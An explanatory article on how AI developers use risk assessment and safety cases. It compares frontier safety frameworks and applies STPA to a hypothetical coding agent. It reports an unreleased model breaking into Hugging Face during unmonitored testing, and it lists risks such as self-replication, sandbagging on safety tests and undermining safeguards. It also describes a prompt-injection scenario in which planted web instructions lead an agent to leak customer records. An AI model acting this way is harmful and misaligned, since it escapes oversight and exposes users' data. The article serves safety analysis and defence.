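# How AI developers organise risk assessment and safety cases, and how this shapes release decisions

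## What risk assessment and safety cases are, and where they enter an AI company's work

Risk assessment means working out what harm a product could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a particular use. AI companies took both from older industries, and their purpose is easiest to see when a finished model awaits release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the level of cyber ability the company calls Critical. OpenAI believed that, given the right tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, without a person steering each step.

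That finding did not settle whether to release the model, because OpenAI still had to know who would get it and through which product, what the most malicious users would try, how often the safeguards would stop them, and what damage would follow when the safeguards failed. The answers depend on how the model is released as well as on the model itself. A model offered through a monitored service, where staff can close accounts, carries a different risk from the same model offered as a free download that anyone can alter. Some risk remains even with every safeguard in place, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

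### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Engineers have had terms for these ideas for decades. *Safety aspects* (2014), also called Guide 51, defines them for people who write safety standards, and was published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it.

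For a model like Astra, the hazard is its ability to find and exploit flaws. A hazardous event would be a criminal using it to break into a hospital's network, and the harm would be to patients whose treatment stops. The guide splits the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In this example, those depend on how many criminals can access the model, how often one of them gets past the safeguards and succeeds, and whether the hospital notices in time to switch to paper records. A company can work on any of these. AI researchers tend to use the term "threat model" instead, meaning a description of how a model's abilities could lead to a harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases from an engineering perspective, treats the hazardous event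 as the nearest equivalent to a threat model.

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A safe product therefore still carries some risk, and whether it counts as safe depends on what is tolerable. ISO/IEC also advise writers to avoid the adjective "safety" where it adds nothing, and to write "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". British operators of plants and railways must keep reducing a risk unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, trace that duty to a 1949 court case over the death of a coal board employee. AI has no comparable rule. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, acknowledges in its survey *Common Elements of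 Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

### The order of work

The risk management vocabulary of ISO (2009) lists context, identification, analysis, evaluation, treatment and monitoring, in the order the work follows.

1. **Scope.** The assessors settle what the system is, who will use it and where. ISO/IEC ask for the likely users and others whom the product affects, then for the intended use, then for "reasonably foreseeable misuse": uses that the supplier never intended but that predictable human behaviour will produce.
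2. **Identify.** They look for hazards at every stage of the product's life, up to its disposal.
3. **Analyse.** They estimate how probable and how severe each harm is. (The ISO/IEC guide folds identification into analysis, which can confuse anyone reading the two vocabularies side by side.)
4. **Evaluate.** They compare the estimate with what is tolerable.
5. **Treat.** If the risk is too high, they reduce it.
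6. **Monitor.** They watch whether the safeguards go on working and whether the conditions they assumed still hold.

The preferred way to treat a risk is to change the design so that the hazard disappears or shrinks. Guards and protective devices come next, and instructions to the user come last. Design changes come first because they tend to keep working, while guards break or people bypass them, and many people never read the instructions.

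Feakins and colleagues apply this to a language model that has picked up knowledge useful for chemical or biological weapons. Designing out the hazard would mean removing all such material from the training data, and they think there is too much data to do so completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers, so that it refuses dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds a further layer of safety training, but some risk remains. Training on human ratings can also make a model more prone to flatter its users. The risk owner, the person or body answerable for accepting the remaining risk, has to weigh this new risk too. The steps form a loop because the assessors must check the effects of each fix.

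### Safety cases before AI

A safety case is meant to explain why a developer's test results should reassure anyone. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives it four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. The claim has to concern outcomes, because a developer could truthfully say "we ran the best available tests" about a dangerous product. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year.

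Safety cases began in British nuclear power. A fire at the Windscale reactor site in 1957 led Parliament to pass a licensing law in 1959, which it revised and then consolidated in the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. Sujan et al. and Feakins et al. both date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. Today, the conditions attached to each site's licence include one that requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and another on reviewing safety cases periodically, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

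Other industries followed, usually after fatal accidents. The British offshore industry adopted safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Rail adopted them in 1994, after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash. Privatisation was as much a reason, because the railway had been split among many companies and somebody had to show that it was still safe as a whole. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its procurement standard in 1996. Sujan and colleagues later compared safety case practice in six industries: nuclear power, petrochemicals (which includes offshore oil), railways, defence, civil aviation and cars.

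Safety cases spread as regulators moved from prescriptive to goal-setting regimes. Under a prescriptive regime, the regulator sets a specific rule, such as how thick a pressure vessel's wall must be, and the operator shows that it has complied. Under a goal-setting regime, the regulator sets the aim, and the operator has to argue that its particular plant, as it is run, achieves that aim. Independent assessors then look for flaws in the argument. Critics of prescription said that an operator could satisfy every rule without understanding its own risks, and that rules written for older equipment got in the way of new equipment. Goal-setting shifts more of the thinking to the operator, but the regulator needs enough skilled people to judge arguments that all look different, and Sujan and colleagues found that regulators were short of them.

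Safety cases can go badly wrong, as one did for Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. It caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all fourteen people aboard died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalled that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the manufacturers, that nobody at the aircraft's base had any part in it, and that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Some 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or had no proper mitigation. He called this "paper safety". He still considered safety cases invaluable and wanted the ministry to keep them, as long as its own people wrote them, kept them short and called them "risk cases", so that nobody began by assuming the aircraft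 was safe.

It is unclear whether safety cases reduce accidents. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation built on them works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted them because stating one's reasoning seems obviously better than leaving it unspoken. Regulators certify airliners without safety cases, and airliners have extremely low accident rates. The evidence in favour of safety cases is mostly practitioners' opinion. A study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand found that the sector still regarded the safety case as the most effective way to manage safety, despite its shortcomings.

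### How the work reached AI companies

AI developers first set out their approach to risk assessment in company policies. In 2023 METR proposed that developers publish protocols committing them to test for severe risks and act on the results. The first protocol appeared that September, and OpenAI (2025) dates its own, the Preparedness Framework, to December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such documents, now usually called safety frameworks. By March 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop, and eight set conditions for halting a deployment.

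A company can use a threshold to decide when to be concerned about a model, but the threshold does not by itself show that a model below it is safe or that the safeguards on a model above it are good enough. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues separately proposed filling that gap with safety cases, a method borrowed from other industries. Buhl and colleagues favoured them mainly because an explicit argument exposes its own weak points, and because a developer can change its methods as the technology changes without waiting for a new rule. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make an adequate case for systems with much more dangerous abilities.

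Both proposals drew on the use of safety cases in other industries. Clymer and colleagues introduced the safety case as a method used in six British industries, citing a 2016 review by Sujan and colleagues. The review confirms that these industries use safety cases, but it found no evidence on whether they work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence was thin. The argument for borrowing the method therefore rests on the reasonable but unproven assumption that making people write down their reasoning helps.

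The idea still spread quickly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, set up a research programme on them. Feakins and colleagues think part of the engineering practice was lost in the process. In engineering, a safety case starts when development starts and ends when the system leaves service. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its makers took throughout the design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. The AI version, they argue, typically appears once the model is finished and reasons from the developer's failure to find anything wrong. This criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who do mention safety cases that begin before development and continue through a system's life, though they too use deployment as their main example.

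OpenAI, at least, has since moved the work earlier. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which implies that OpenAI did not yet have them. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and described three stages: research inside sealed-off computer environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to pass from one stage to the next. Release is therefore the last of several decisions, and by then the company's own staff may have been using the model for some time.

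### Four documents

Anyone who follows a release will run into four kinds of document, and their names do little to tell them apart.

| Document | What it covers | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The whole company | The severe risks it tracks, and what it will do when a model reaches a given level |
| System card | One model | The tests the developer ran and the safeguards it applied, published with the model |
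| Risk report | One model, or all the models a company is running at a given date | The company's own assessment of the risk that remains |
| Safety case | One system in one stated setting | The argument that the system is safe enough there |

"System" in the last row covers the model, the safeguards around it and the terms on which people get access. A company can have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with High capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not a release is planned. Since May 2026, OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties such as those under the EU's AI Act. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

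People most often confuse the framework with the safety case. A developer can follow its framework fully and still have no safety case, because the framework may set its thresholds at the wrong level. Buhl and colleagues therefore require the safety case to justify the framework too, by explaining why a model that stays below the thresholds would be safe enough to deploy as the company intends. A system card can provide much of the evidence for that argument without including the argument itself.

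### Two places to start

A company can start an assessment from a fixed list of severe outcomes, such as a biological attack or a crippled power grid, and ask whether the model could contribute to any of them.

Risk assessment can also start from the deployment. The company then derives the hazards from the system, its purpose, its users and its surroundings.

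## Starting from a list of catastrophic risks

A company that starts from a list of catastrophic risks must first decide how bad a harm has to be to go on it. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It calls harm on that scale "severe" and says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

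The current version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite that would involve outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company was still rating models on its existing scale on 5 November.

### How a risk gets onto OpenAI's list

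Severity alone does not put a risk on the list. OpenAI tracks a risk, which means testing for it at each major release and preparing safeguards in advance, only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Somebody can describe a plausible chain of causes from the model's ability to the harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the ability with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
3. At least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
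4. The harm is "net new": nobody could bring it about at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
5. People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Three areas currently meet OpenAI's criteria. For each, OpenAI defines two levels of ability. A model at the High level makes an existing way of causing severe harm significantly easier, and a model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented one.

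| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a person with basic technical training to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
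| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, or for several months delivers progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model rated High in biology or cyber. For a model rated High in self-improvement, it requires only tighter security around the model.

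The second criterion makes the list depend partly on what OpenAI can measure. OpenAI took nuclear and radiological abilities off the tracked list in 2025, even though a nuclear weapon would meet any threshold for severity. It reasoned that the necessary expertise is classified, that a builder would need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. Those abilities are now among five "research categories", for which OpenAI develops threat models and tests but has set no High or Critical level. The other four are a model's abilities to act for long periods without direction, to copy itself and survive unaided, to deliberately underperform on safety tests, and to undermine safeguards. Some of these matter mainly because they could make the tests or safeguards for the tracked risks unreliable.

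OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, saying that many of the dangers needed society-wide solutions and that the category did not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would deal with these dangers through its usage rules and by investigating influence operations. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list, with a threshold that refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". The two companies sell similar products and had access to much the same research, so their criteria evidently leave a good deal to judgement.

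The 2025 revision also removed the two lowest levels, Low and Medium, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk, and that safety experts disagreed about the changes. Some praised the clearer categories and the new attention to models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks. He conceded that any decent model would now count as at least Medium, but thought the lower levels had helped people see how far a model had moved along the scale.

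### Why OpenAI has two definitions

OpenAI's second list, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, has a much lower bar. It includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. A mass poisoning that killed 200 people would count here and fall below the bar in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI lists four categories:

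- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the industry abbreviates to CBRN
- harmful manipulation, which includes election interference
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

The lower bar comes from the law. When OpenAI (2026) published the document, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. Keeping the two documents separate lets the company revise its own definitions as its practice changes, without matching them to a statute each time.

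One of these laws is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading the control of its developer or user. California's list doesn't include manipulation, which OpenAI took from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it lists the same four categories as OpenAI's second framework.

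Signatories to the Code must also look for systemic risks beyond those four. This partly answers the objection that a fixed list misses risks its writers didn't think of. OpenAI says it uses several structured processes to identify risks, but its published list contains only the Code's four categories.

The law leaves the thresholds largely to the companies. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses them, according to the extracts that METR collected. The Code requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. OpenAI met this requirement for biology and cyber largely by reusing its own High and Critical levels as Tiers 2 and 3, in almost the same words. The same abilities trigger action under a bar of 50 deaths and a bar of thousands, although the lower bar might be expected to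 trigger it earlier. This is defensible for biological weapons, because a model's ability to help a novice make one does not determine how many people the weapon kills. It is harder to defend for cyberattacks, which vary widely in scale. For manipulation, OpenAI published no tiers and called its approach exploratory. The published framework is a summary for EU purposes, so the full version may go further.

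### What other companies list

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that make a risk suitable for this kind of framework: the model adds risk beyond existing tools, the harm would be severe and large in scale, a credible path leads to it, and it would strike quickly or be irreversible. OpenAI uses similar criteria but also requires that the relevant ability be measurable.

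The Forum found growing agreement on three areas of risk: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, which covers models that pursue their own goals and models that rapidly improve themselves. It found no standard figure for severity. It suggested tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale economic damage, which is a tenth or less of OpenAI's threshold. It also noted that the British government's risk register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths.

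METR compared twelve company frameworks in December 2025. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, ten covered cyberattacks, six covered automated AI research and only two covered manipulation. The outliers are Cohere, whose list includes child sexual exploitation and insecure computer code, and NVIDIA, whose list includes large-scale unlawful discrimination. NVIDIA also makes its risk categories depend on the model's intended use.

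The table shows four of the frameworks in the versions METR compared. Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026.

| Company | Categories | Bar for action | How it sets the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations | A level of ability, such as significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use CBRN weapons | Pairs each capability threshold with the safeguards it requires |
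| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Abilities that may heighten the risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards | Traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and picks out the smallest set of abilities a model needs to follow them |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks | A catastrophic outcome that the model would uniquely enable | Works back from outcomes to threat scenarios |
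| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Numerical thresholds | Relies heavily on benchmark scores |

In Google DeepMind's list, "misalignment" means a model behaving differently from how its developers intend. In September 2025 the company expanded this entry to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down. Meta's list had no entry for loss of control.

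Meta gives the clearest account of working backwards. It begins with a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known chemical and biological weapons of medium impact to people with low or moderate skills. It then writes threat scenarios that would be enough to produce that outcome. In one, a small cell learns enough science and practical technique to succeed at complex laboratory work. In another, the cell can carry out the relevant procedures consistently. Next, Meta asks which abilities a model would need to make the scenario possible. Frontier Model Forum gives PhD-level proficiency in biology as an example. Finally, Meta rates the model by how much it would help someone carry out the scenario. A model that would uniquely enable them to do so is rated critical, and if Meta cannot reduce that risk, it stops development. Models that would help less are rated moderate or high. Meta rates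 the model for a proposed form of release, whether closed, limited or with weights that anyone can download, so its method does include the setting at the end.

Whether a model "uniquely" enables something depends on the alternatives it is compared with, and companies choose different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. In the version the Frontier Model Forum examined, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before safeguards. Meta compares a new model with everything already available, including its rivals' models. A baseline that moves with the market is realistic, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If five companies in turn each release a model slightly more helpful to an attacker than the last, the attacker ends up with much more help even though no single release added much. A fixed baseline avoids this but can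 put a careful company at a disadvantage when others release similar models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements in that situation, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and finds that overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

### One risk from outcome to test

Biological weapons are an example of how a risk on the list becomes a test. The outcome of concern is a non-state group using a known biological agent to kill a large number of people.

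The threat model adds who would cause the harm and the steps they would take. OpenAI assumes a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and divides the process into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Such a person could read published science long before AI models existed. The worry is that a model could provide help that previously required an expert at hand, especially when laboratory work goes wrong.

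A model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice enough meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what the novice could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. If the novice could have created the threat using a search engine, the model has not reached the threshold.

The tests have to stand in for the real event, which nobody can ethically run. Specialists write questions on sensitive knowledge for each of the five stages, including how to solve laboratory problems. OpenAI also checks whether the model can use relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online. Because a determined attacker would try to get round the model's refusals, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and its best supporting software. It decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have crossed the threshold. If it needs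 more evidence, it can bring in experts to probe the model or commission laboratory studies.

OpenAI says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not prove that it has. When OpenAI could not rule this out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed the threshold. It also regards any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after release. Estimating the probability of an attack from a score is a separate problem.

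Once OpenAI decides that a model has reached High, it identifies the plausible ways the proposed release could lead to the harm and matches each one to a safeguard. It might rely on refusals that users cannot easily defeat, on monitoring that catches a malicious user in time, or on restricting access to people it trusts.

### The case for starting with the worst outcomes

The main argument for starting from a list is that it focuses attention on the most severe risks. A general-purpose model can go wrong in thousands of ways, most of them minor, and a team that worked through them all in order might never reach the few that could kill thousands of people. A company cannot safely learn about those few from its first accident. The Frontier Model Forum adds that governments broadly agree on these dangers, whereas views of other AI harms vary with culture. This agreement makes it easier for companies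 to share threat models and tests.

A list also lets a company set thresholds before it has a product to sell. OpenAI made this point in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had first published the framework in December 2023, well before models approached that level, to guide what it would do when they did. OpenAI therefore had a definition to measure Astra against, and it paused some of its work. By 18 August, a significant amount of research on Astra and on cyber capabilities was still on hold until the company could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

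Setting a threshold early helps much less if the company has not worked out what to do when a model reaches it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. It wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified them, and that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework only after Astra had come close enough to Critical for the company to pause work. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level.

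A threshold written years ahead can also be ambiguous. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in cyber, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework's safeguards column requires them for any large-scale internal use of a High model, but its risk column mentions long-range autonomy. OpenAI had set no High or Critical level for long-range autonomy that could have settled the dispute, because it was one of the research categories.

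### What a list can miss

Some harms fall below the bar however common they become. A chatbot that slightly worsened the mental health of millions of people might do enormous damage without causing any incident with 50 deaths. It might also fail OpenAI's fifth criterion, since the harm would build up slowly and might be reversible. Developers answer that the list is only one part of their safety work. OpenAI says its other safeguards cover many harms below the bar, and that it studies effects on users' emotional well-being separately. The Frontier Model Forum describes these frameworks as an extra layer added to ordinary risk management. That answer is fair but incomplete, because the framework is where the company commits to withholding a model. A harm that the company handles elsewhere may get plenty of attention and still have no threshold that stops a release.

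A list also cannot contain a hazard that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's first criterion excludes such hazards by design, because somebody has to describe the path to harm before the company will track it. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework had included a process for seeking out unlisted risks. Mowshowitz argued that the point of having a category for unknown dangers is that nobody has to identify them first. Such a category is hard to apply in practice, since a company cannot write a test for a danger it has not imagined, but the company could still leave a safety margin or release a model in stages. Developers reply that they revise their lists. Some of them, according to Frontier Model Forum, study how people use released models and consult experts from fields outside the current list, but much of that evidence arrives only after release.

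A third weakness is that the list fixes which harms count before the developer considers the deployment setting. OpenAI does consider the proposed deployment, and it reassesses a model when conditions change significantly, for instance when it lets customers retrain the model or releases the weights. Details of the setting can change the size of a listed risk, but they do not add new risks to the list.

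A developer can also overlook a hazard on its list because of the setting in which it arises. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had already warned of models with cyber abilities that could bypass the sealed environments and monitoring meant to contain them. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model, because the company had underestimated what it could do. The framework's safeguards against misalignment apply to "large-scale internal deployment", and its cyber entry does not mention test runs. If the assessment had begun with the test itself, OpenAI's staff would have had to ask what the model could connect to and who was watching. They might still have answered wrongly, since they had misjudged the model's ability.

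Developers have a reason for considering the setting later. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a nuclear plant has a clearly defined use and a general-purpose AI model does not, so a developer has to anticipate a far wider range of risks. This argument is strong for a chatbot that anyone can use for anything, but weaker for a product like GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI built it to find and exploit security flaws and, as CNA reported, released it to a small group of vetted customers, so the company knew the purpose, the users and much of the setting before release.

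## Starting from the system and its intended use

When a company knows that much about a product, it can start as safety engineers normally do, by describing the system, its surroundings and its limits, and deriving the hazards from that description. For example, a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein has different hazards in intensive care than in a bedroom at home, where everyone may be asleep when the alarm sounds.

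Much of the work of describing a system is listing the people it affects. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a standard from IEEE, an association of engineers, lists the people a self-driving car affects, including drivers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. The description also has to cover foreseeable misuse, which they say most organisations do not examine systematically.

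Engineers use set procedures to identify hazards from the description, so that the result depends less on what each person happens to think of. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes a quantity in the design, such as the flow of coolant through a pipe, and applies fixed guidewords to get deviations such as no flow, more flow and less flow. The team then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team divides the system into parts and asks how each part could fail, why, with what effect, and what would detect the failure.

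Both procedures are easiest to apply when everyone knows what each part should do, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that general-purpose AI strains methods designed for bounded, predictable systems. Accidents can also result from interactions between parts that each work as designed. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), set out in a 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas, addresses these accidents by treating safety as a control problem. It examines which people and components control which parts of the system, and how their commands can go wrong. Mylius (2025) proposes STPA for AI companies in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* and notes that the aviation, car, rail and defence industries already use it.

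### STPA on a coding agent

In a hypothetical example, an AI company sells a coding agent to firms. An agent is a model that works in a loop, planning a step, using a tool and reading the result before it plans the next step. An engineer at one of the firms describes a bug. The agent reads the firm's code repository, looks things up on the internet, edits the code and runs it. It then proposes a change, which the engineer accepts or rejects.

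The analysts write the description first:

- **Purpose:** fixing bugs and adding features in the firm's own software.
- **Users:** the firm's engineers, who are skilled and short of time.
- **Surroundings:** the repository, a test computer with passwords and access keys on it, the public internet, and the automatic process that puts accepted changes into the live service.
- **Limits:** the agent may propose changes but may not put them live.
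- **Foreseeable misuse:** engineers accept changes unread, or lend the agent their own passwords to save time.

STPA has four stages. In the first, analysts identify the losses, meaning the outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to AI agents and suggests listing everyone the agent affects, asking what each person values, and restating each value as a loss. For a user who values privacy, the loss would be a loss of privacy.

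From the losses the analysts work back to hazards. In STPA the word has a narrower meaning than in the ISO/IEC guide: a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. Aboard Nimrod XV230, fuel was a hazard in the guide's sense. In STPA the hazard would be fuel leaking where it can reach a hot pipe, which is a state that a designer can forbid. The coding agent has at least three hazards:

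1. Confidential data is on its way to an address that the firm has not approved. Outsiders could obtain the firm's code or its customers' records.
2. The live service is running a change that nobody has properly checked. The service could fail or destroy data.
3. The agent is working on a computer that its task does not cover. People outside the firm could suffer the damage.

Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "confidential data must not leave for an unapproved address". This is still too vague to implement, so the other three stages are used to work out what meeting it would require.

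In the second stage, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows every controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. A controller may be a person, a team, a program or the agent itself.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Sets what the model refuses; sets default permissions | Monitoring data, complaints |
| Firm's administrator | Chooses which folders and which websites the agent may reach | Usage logs |
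| Engineer | Sets tasks; opens internet access; accepts or rejects changes | The agent's summary, test results |
| Agent | Reads files; edits code; runs code; sends web requests | File contents, error messages, web pages |

Even this small table shows two weak points. The engineer learns what the agent did largely from the agent's own summary, and some of the agent's feedback is web pages that strangers wrote.

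In the third stage, the analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. They do not yet ask why it would happen or whether a safeguard exists. Here are the four ways for a single command, the engineer opening internet access for a task:

| How the command can be unsafe | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent cannot look up known security flaws, and builds a flawed component into the service (hazard 2) |
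| Somebody gives it, and it causes a hazard | The engineer opens access while the agent can read customer records (hazard 1) |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The engineer opens access first and removes the records afterwards (hazard 1) |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Access stays open after the task, and the agent still has it during the next one, which involves confidential files (hazard 1) |

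A reviewer worried about leaks might never have written down the first row, because closing the connection looks like the safe choice.

The last stage is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about. For example, a competent engineer might open the connection with customer records in reach because a colleague copied the records into a test folder a year ago and nothing on the engineer's screen shows it. Or the agent may ask for permission forty times a day and the engineer has stopped reading the requests, a kind of fatigue that Doshi and colleagues describe.

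The analysts also look for scenarios in which the engineer does everything right. Suppose the connection is open for a good reason, and the agent visits a page where a stranger has planted instructions for AI agents. The agent follows them and posts the records. It had permission to read the file and to visit the page, and combining the two made the leak possible. Doshi and colleagues cite such a case on GitHub, a code-hosting site.

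Safety requirements follow from the scenarios, and they are much more specific than the constraints:

1. A program outside the model checks every message to the internet. Once the agent has opened a confidential file, the program lets messages go only to approved addresses, until the task ends and the program has cleared the agent's memory.
2. No change goes live until it has passed the tests and a second engineer has approved it. The agent has no means of altering this rule.
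3. The agent receives access keys made for the task, which expire with it. The firm keeps all other keys off the test computer.

Doshi and colleagues show how a developer could enforce a requirement like the first one. In their example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues the reason. The private information leaks without any attacker being involved. The researchers translate the requirement that emails contain only essential details into a rule that nothing private to the user may flow into an email to someone else. A program that intercepts each tool call would enforce this rule regardless of the model's output. Ambiguous cases would need the user's confirmation, and harmless ones would go through without it.

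Checking software tested a mathematical model of the scheme and quickly found leaks with the rules switched off, but found none with the rules on. The program itself had not yet been built. The scheme also depends on correct labels, because a rule about private data does not protect a private file that somebody has marked as public.

### The same agent from a risk list

An assessor who starts from OpenAI's three tracked categories asks instead whether the model behind the same product could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers unaided, or automate AI research. The firm bought the agent to fix bugs, but the underlying model may be able to answer detailed biology questions, and anyone who steals an engineer's password can use it for that. The skills needed to repair software overlap with those needed to attack it. If the customer is an AI company, the agent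 may already be automating some of its research. The assessor tests the model against the thresholds and calls for safeguards if it reaches one, and hardly any of this depends on what the firm keeps in its repository.

The table compares the two assessments of this constructed example.

| What could happen | Does starting from the deployment find it? | Does starting from the risk list find it? |
|---|---|---|
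| Customer records leak in a web request | Yes | No, it falls far below the bar |
| An unchecked change brings the service down | Yes | No, unless the service is critical enough to reach the bar |
| The agent attacks computers outside the firm | Yes, as a matter of connections, keys and permissions | Yes, as a matter of ability |
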